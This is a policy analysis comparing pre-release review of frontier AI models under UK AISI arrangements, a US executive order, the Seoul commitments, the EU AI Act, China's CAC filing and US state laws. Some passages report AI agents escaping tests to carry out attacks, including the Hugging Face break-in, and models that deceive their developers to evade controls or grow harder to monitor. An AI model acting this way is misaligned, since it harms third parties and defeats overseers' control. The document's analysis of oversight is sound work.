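In September 2026 UK AISI lost access to at least one important model. According to The Indian Express, the institute disclosed in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

Later that month, news organisations reported that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the American government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the justification "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

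The Indian Express reports that the administration asked the companies to withhold their models until American authorities considered them secure, whereas Bloomberg writes that it "told" them to. No published order supports Bloomberg's stronger wording. But even a request would have carried weight, because in June the Commerce Department had treated access to Anthropic's models by foreign nationals, which British government testers are, as an export.

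The order of the reviews matters because there is little time before a launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If both governments start at once, each can have the full 40 days. If Britain must wait for a 30-day American review, it has ten days left, and it may have none if the American review runs late.

Washington had a respectable reason to review the model first. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to intelligence agencies, and a government may want to know what it can do before a foreign government, even an ally, gets access. But UK AISI had more money than its American counterpart and a record of finding faults in American models, so keeping a model from it also reduced what Washington and the developer could learn before launch. A simultaneous review would have had much smaller drawbacks for the United States.

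The administration changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had retained early access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes that meeting, at Dumfries House in Scotland, as a summit of frontier AI leaders at which the King urged the industry to establish controls.

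Personal diplomacy succeeded, though the summit agreements gave Britain little to invoke. At Bletchley the governments had agreed to collaborate on testing "as appropriate", and in Seoul the companies had left the choice of official testers to their home governments. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan, the minister announcing it, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

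Britain has no frontier AI law to rely on if the US government changes its position again. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but Parliament has not passed any. A law could require developers to submit a model for British testing before selling it in Britain. That would have given the government no power over Mythos 5.1, because no British organisation could use it, and American export controls could still stop a developer from complying.

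For now the government is relying on funding and companies' promises. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that, the same month, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee how they would respond to a warning from the institute or from British intelligence. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said the company could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release a model.

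Both added that they don't always control a model that another company hosts. The larger limitation is that the developer decides whether the evidence is convincing, and UK AISI can't produce much evidence about a model it hasn't seen.

### Summit commitments and executive orders compared

The summit commitments and the June 2026 order are both voluntary for developers but differ in almost every other respect. The table compares Executive Order 14409 with the Seoul company commitments, which are the summits' most specific statement on release.

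| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The companies that signed, in several countries | US federal agencies; developers may take part |
| By what force | A public promise | Agencies must obey a lawful order; developers have no duty under it |
| Who sets the threshold | Each company, with advice from its home government "as appropriate" | Federal officials, with the Director of the NSA in the decisive role |
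| Which risks count | Severe risks that each company identifies | Hacking ability |
| What is public | The company's safety framework and the reasons for changes, apart from sensitive details | The order itself; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
| What happens on refusal | Public criticism | No penalty under the order, though officials may use other powers |
| How easily it is undone | A company can rewrite its framework if it explains why | A president can revoke the order at any time |

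The ministers at the Seoul summit singled out chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control, but not hacking, which is the executive order's only concern. A company can still include hacking in its own framework, as OpenAI does.

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 placed a legal duty on developers, but President Biden could not bind Mistral in Paris or Zhipu.ai in Beijing. The summits got promises from those companies as well as from American ones, but no authority could enforce the promises.

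President Trump revoked the 2023 order, whereas the Seoul commitments still exist. But the commitments are less durable than they look, because a company can weaken its framework one revision at a time and still call itself a signatory. A revocation is public and has a date, so everyone knows that the duty has ended.

### One model on two routes

A hypothetical American developer has signed the Seoul commitments and nearly finished a model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws and combining them into attacks. It plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

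On the summit route, the release would go roughly like this:

1. The developer tests the model against the hacking threshold in its own safety framework and finds that the model has crossed it.
2. It offers UK AISI access under their voluntary agreement, provided that Washington doesn't object. The institute breaks through the safeguards and tells the developer how.
3. The developer improves the safeguards and judges the remaining risk. If it finds the risk tolerable, it may release the model. If not, it has promised to wait, even if a rival is about to launch.
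4. Suppose it launches on 1 April although UK AISI still has doubts. The institute can publish its findings, and journalists and lawmakers can accuse the developer of breaking its word. The commitments give no government a way to withdraw the model.

Under Executive Order 14409, the same developer would go through different steps:

1. It asks the government whether the model is covered. It may also choose not to ask, in which case the order's process never starts.
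2. Officials run the classified benchmark and find that the model's hacking ability is above the threshold. The developer may not learn how far above.
3. From 30 January, up to 30 days before the partner release, the developer gives the government access. The two sides may also choose the partners together, perhaps adding a water company or a hospital network.
4. The period ends on 1 March. The government need not announce a verdict, and the developer can go ahead whatever the testers found.
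5. If officials are alarmed, they can ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6. They can also try to impose an export licence, as they did with Fable 5, but that power comes from a different law.

An American developer can be on the summit route and the executive order route at once, and one can block the other. In September 2026, the White House wanted to review models first, which would have stopped the summit route at its second step.

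The result in this example depends on what the model can do, how it is released and who developed it. If the model were dangerous in biology but poor at hacking, the developer's Seoul framework could still require it to hold the model back, while the executive order would not apply. The developer's Seoul promise would be most valuable if it planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall the model afterwards, but American officials have reportedly exempted open-weight models from their tests. If the developer were DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, neither the Seoul promises nor the order would let anyone outside China examine the model before the public could download it.

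## Rules that apply before launch in the European Union and China

Unlike the summit commitments and Executive Order 14409, the European Union and China both place legal duties on a developer before launch. In the EU, the developer of a very powerful model must study its risks and report to the European Commission, but decides for itself whether those risks are acceptable. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must test it, mostly for forbidden content, and can't launch until the authorities accept its filing.

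### What the European Union asks of a developer

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models "with systemic risk". These models are capable enough to cause serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to spread that harm widely through the products built on them. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

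artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the provision that lists the main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

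The details are in a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 and that companies may choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time. For a company that signs, the process runs as follows:

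1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can reject a company's argument that its model is a harmless exception.
2. It confirms a safety framework, which describes how it will assess risks and what safeguards each level of risk requires. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
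3. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
4. It analyses each risk. This means gathering outside information such as incident records, testing the model, working out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how bad the harm would be.
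5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and goes back to step 3.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains the assessment and the reasons for going ahead.

Step 5 is the release decision. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, summarises the rule as a "go/no-go" decision that depends on whether the company deems the risks acceptable. The company both writes and applies the criteria. It must justify them and describe any part that governments or other outsiders play in the decision, but it doesn't have to involve outsiders.

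The Seoul commitments also let each company set its own limits. The European version improves on them because a regulator sees the company's reasoning without redactions and can fine the company for giving it false information. A company can still set itself a very generous limit, but it has to defend that limit to the regulator.

Article 55 of the Act requires companies to test very capable models but doesn't mention outside testers, and a recital allows internal or external testing "as appropriate". However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test these models. The requirement to use outside evaluators actually comes from the Code, which has two exceptions. A company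 can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could realistically apply, because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. But a company could also cause a shortage by offering evaluators too little time.

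### Why no approval is needed

Suppose a company signs the Code and plans to launch a model in Europe on 1 June 2027. On 1 February it decides the size of the training run and so knows the model will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 February and confirm its framework by 15 March, four weeks after the notice. The Code also requires this confirmation at least two weeks before launch, but that deadline would be 18 May, so the March date applies. The company tests the model in April and May, decides that the risks are acceptable, and writes its report.

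On 1 June the company can launch without a reply from anyone. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, points out that the AI Office must have the Model Report before the company places the model on the market. But neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait while officials read it. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late, by 22 June in this case. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

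The officials could still object at any time. They would have more than three months after the February notice to ask questions, whereas the voluntary American review lasts 30 days at most. A company would be foolish to ignore the officials, because of what the Commission can do afterwards.

The duties apply when a company places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the Union. A developer that launches only in America can postpone most of them. Internal use is harder to classify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law exempts some models used purely inside a company, but not models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover models used for internal processes that are essential to a product, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Coding agents used inside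 a company might therefore be covered. An experiment on an unfinished model probably isn't, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Companies that did not sign the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which matters most for a release decision, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The list of signatories the Commission published that August included no major Chinese developer.

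A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission has warned that it may send such companies more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account, so signing may earn a company some credit, though it doesn't prove compliance.

Still, refusing to sign the Code gives a company some freedom. Meta isn't bound by the Code's deadlines or its requirement for a Model Report. Under the Act alone, Meta has to notify the Commission of a new model, do its own assessment and keep technical documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them, but it doesn't have to send a safety report before launch. Meta is right that the Code goes further than the Act on this point, and this extra requirement is also the best reason to have the Code.

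An open licence can exempt a developer from some of the documentation duties, but not if its model is classed as having systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer could therefore have to submit a risk assessment to the EU for an open-weight model that the US government doesn't want to review.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

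The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission now has four main powers over general-purpose models.

It can demand documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the developer has to answer.

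The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, as published on the European Commission's website, allows this if the developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. They can ask for access to the model, through its programming interface or other technical means, or to its source code. The AI Office has to consult the board that represents the member states before it begins an evaluation.

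The third power covers the model's availability. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches no such condition to a recall, although a recall is more drastic, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect good evidence anyway. The developer can instead offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make its promises binding. In June, Anthropic got Fable 5 back by making promises to the US Commerce Department, but the European procedure was written in advance.

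Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can use its fourth power to fine a developer that refuses. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, denies access or ignores a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. A company might accept that fine to beat a rival to market, so the threat of having to withdraw the model is more serious. The developer can reply to the Commission's findings before it pays anything, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

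The Commission clearly has these powers once a model is on the market, but it is doubtful that it can use them before launch. Article 92 doesn't expressly let it evaluate unreleased models, although Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. A developer could argue that an unreleased research model is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission could point to the duty to notify it during training and to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development. No court has settled the question.

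### How the Commission used its powers in 2026

For a year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the "first tool of choice" and says that the Commission may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting those powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's company represents developers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

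According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. News reports that mention only the 30 companies can therefore make the safety inquiry seem much bigger than it is. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

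Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, according to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. Under the rules for general-purpose models, however, the developer "shall supply" the information, so a company that treated a reply as optional because of the title would be taking a risk. Virkkunen later said that all the major developers had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

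The Commission's public statements became tougher after the summer's attacks by escaped AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes mentioning a recall in connection with particular incidents as new for Brussels. Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act doesn't contain that rule. A developer may sell a dangerous model if it judges that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra on that basis.

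In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The developers have a decent argument if the escaped model was an unreleased prototype, because the Act's definition excludes those. The argument fails if a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe. Both companies also signed the Code, which calls for managing risks during development as well as afterwards. A rule that ignored tests would make little sense for hacking agents, because their break-ins affected people who were not customers, regardless of whether the model was on sale.

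On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

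According to the law firm BCLP, the Code gives a developer two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These strict deadlines can only work for incidents that the developer notices.

Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step, so what the October headlines called an "investigation" was still an exchange of questions and answers. By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluations, restrictions or fines. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case that will stand up in court, but developers now replace their best models within months. At this pace, a model could leave the market before the Commission finished examining it.

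Uuk describes an open letter that asked European leaders to use their full range of powers. Its signatories, who included three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about training compute and test results. This is the right priority, because officials who can't tell whether a Model Report is accurate will rarely have the evidence to take stronger action than sending a letter.

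### China: a filing that works as a permit

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot.

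The company first tests its own service and submits a written assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with documents such as its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the national CAC for a final review. A service that passes gets a filing number, which it must display.

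A company can't lawfully open the service to the public until the authorities have accepted its filing, so the procedure works as preclearance, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record and a filing is formally less than a licence. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation. It asked competitors for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on its second attempt, after months. China has published a pass mark, which the United States has not, but Chinese companies evidently can't rely on it alone.

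The CAC publishes a list of the services it accepts. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, 346 by the end of March 2025, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Many are narrow services rather than frontier models, such as an assistant for a bank's customers or a tool for writing advertisements. Companies that only build an app on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration with the provincial office, which the CAC counts separately. The CAC doesn't publish the number of rejections, so outsiders can't work out how hard the review is to pass.

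The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A company that only publishes a model's weights therefore has a good argument that it doesn't need to file.

### The Chinese test

China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but companies follow it because the authorities use it to judge filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

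The company builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks but only 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870.

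The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects that a nervous developer would be tempted to block entirely, such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health. A model may decline at most 15 of 300 questions. This is a good idea that Western regulators could copy, since excessive refusals are a real drawback of safeguards and no American or European rule measures them.

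The samples are large enough that luck has little effect on the results. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would reach 90% on 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. The refusal test, which uses 300 forbidden questions, is less precise. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would still pass it about 10% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the company writes the questions and can train the model on them. Officials partly offset this by running their own tests. The pass mark also suits some harms better than others. A chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten may be tolerable if the worst result is an insult or a false rumour, but that failure rate is far too high for questions about weapons. If the failures were independent, someone who asked ten different questions would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one unacceptable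 answer.

### What each system would stop

| | European Union, models with systemic risk | China, public generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe harm, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Unlawful and politically forbidden content |
| Who tests | The developer, and under the Code usually outside evaluators | The company, then officials |
| Pass mark | The developer's own criteria | Fixed percentages |
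| Condition for launch | Notice and assessment; signatories also send a report | The authorities accept the filing |
| After launch | The Commission can demand information, evaluate, restrict, recall and fine | Officials can order corrections or suspend the service |

A model that can break into a well-defended company network but declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could pass the Chinese test, because none of the three question banks measures hacking ability. In the EU, its developer would have to examine that ability, and could then release the model if it judged the safeguards sufficient. A much weaker model that discussed the killings frankly would fail in China, but the EU's rules on systemic risk would not cover it.

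The two systems overlap a little. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent might well appear in a Chinese company's question bank under terrorism or other illegal content. But refusing one direct question shows only that the safeguard worked on that wording. The European process assesses how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals, and how bad the outcome would be.

China has the stronger procedure because officials review a service before launch and can refuse it. They mostly use this power to protect the state from embarrassing or subversive text. The EU's rules cover the dangers that make frontier models worth reviewing, but they leave the assessment to the company that wants to sell the model. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous release would need the European list of risks and something like the Chinese power to refuse. It would also need limits on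 what officials may refuse, because the Chinese case shows how easily a safety review can become a tool of censorship.

### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese institutions have begun to test for the severe risks that the filing leaves out. A February 2024 technical document, the predecessor of the national standard, urged companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

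In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to test their models for threats before release. The commitments matter most for DeepSeek, which did not sign the earlier ones in Seoul. Like the Seoul commitments, they are voluntary, but they include no explicit promise to withhold a model. Two months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies and has no authority over launches.

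The most detailed work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and lower "yellow lines" as an early warning. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-copying and similar dangers. None of the models, which are now well behind the frontier, crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The tests resemble those of UK AISI more than anything in the Chinese filing.

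The government has adopted some of the same language. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that models could escape human control and that knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could reach people who would misuse it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither document sets a level of dangerous ability at which a company must stop.

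The CAC could add such a test fairly easily, because it already has a legal basis, provincial staff and companies waiting for its decision. But it would be harder to find people who can judge an attack on a simulated network than people who can judge a chatbot's answer about history.

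## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws specifically for frontier models. None requires approval before release, but developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

The California and New York legislatures each passed a stronger bill, forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's governor signed that state's version in December 2025, but an amendment removed the prohibition three months later.

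| Law | Status | Rule on releasing a model | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Amended in March 2026 | No release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
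| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report by the time of release | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Publish a report by the time of release | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Publish a report on each new model | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The bill California vetoed

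SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model to the public or to customers if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or crimes that the model committed with little human oversight. The same test applied to most internal use. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an auditor every year.

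Even under this bill, the developer would have judged the risk itself and launched without needing a permit. But the attorney general could have sued, and a judge could have found that the developer was wrong and stopped the release. Courts already decide which risks are unreasonable in negligence cases, where they weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. With a frontier model, they would have had no reliable figures for the likelihood.

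Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Other critics said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would obstruct open-source development.

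The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and that the veto left them without binding restrictions. He had the stronger case on model size, because a law on large models doesn't stop anyone from writing another on small ones. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. Where a model is used also matters little for some of the worst risks, because instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous if they come from a homework assistant. Newsom's strongest objection, the lack of evidence, was reasonable in 2024 but would be much harder to defend after the hacking incidents of 2026.

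After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around the findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. He still said it "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

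### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and what safeguards they apply. The duty to follow the framework gives SB 53 more force than the Seoul commitments. If a company commits in its framework to holding back a model that fails a biology test, releasing that model anyway breaks the law. California's attorney general could take a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex to court.

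A developer can change its framework, but it must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old version online in the meantime misled the public, since the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published the change on the day it made it would face little risk of such a claim.

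The duty most closely tied to release is to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves nobody time to object before release. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Deployment includes giving a model to selected customers, so a limited release like that of Mythos Preview would count. A reporting delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be unlawful for any model above the compute threshold.

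Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This lets the state learn about a dangerous model before its release, which the June 2026 executive order doesn't ensure.

California developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. The July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the year's most serious incidents, might fall outside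 the reporting duty because it injured nobody and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which has revenue of $500 million. The European Commission could fine the same company $15 million or more. SB 53 doesn't authorise any official to delay or withdraw a model.

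### How New York removed its release standard

The RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 contained a similar provision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the final version drops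 the prohibition and instead requires a transparency report "before or at the time of" deployment.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for hacking, before New York's law took effect. Had the original bill been in force, New York's attorney general could have argued in court that the remaining risk was unreasonable, and OpenAI would have had to defend its safeguards before a judge. Under the final version, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, made a false statement or failed to make a required filing.

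The amendment gave developers similar rules in California and New York and spared them a vague standard, but that vagueness would also have made companies cautious in cases that no legislator had foreseen. New York kept a few provisions that California lacks, notably a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new state office that will receive them and that large developers will help to fund.

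### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The law closely follows California's. Its main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

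A compliance audit is narrower than a safety review. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for help with biological weapons and to add a classifier if the model gives any. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and switched on the classifier. But if the test was too easy, the developer could comply with the framework and still release a dangerous model. The audit is still an improvement, because someone outside the company examines the records behind its public claims.

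The audit is also annual, and at the pace of OpenAI's two Astra releases, a developer would launch four or five models between audits. David Robinson, who recently left a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, puts the time between model generations at "weeks" in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. An Illinois auditor will therefore mostly examine release decisions after customers have the model. The prospect of an audit may still make staff more careful when they approve a release.

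### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Developers do not have to undergo audits, although the headline of Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they do. Under SB 813, nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

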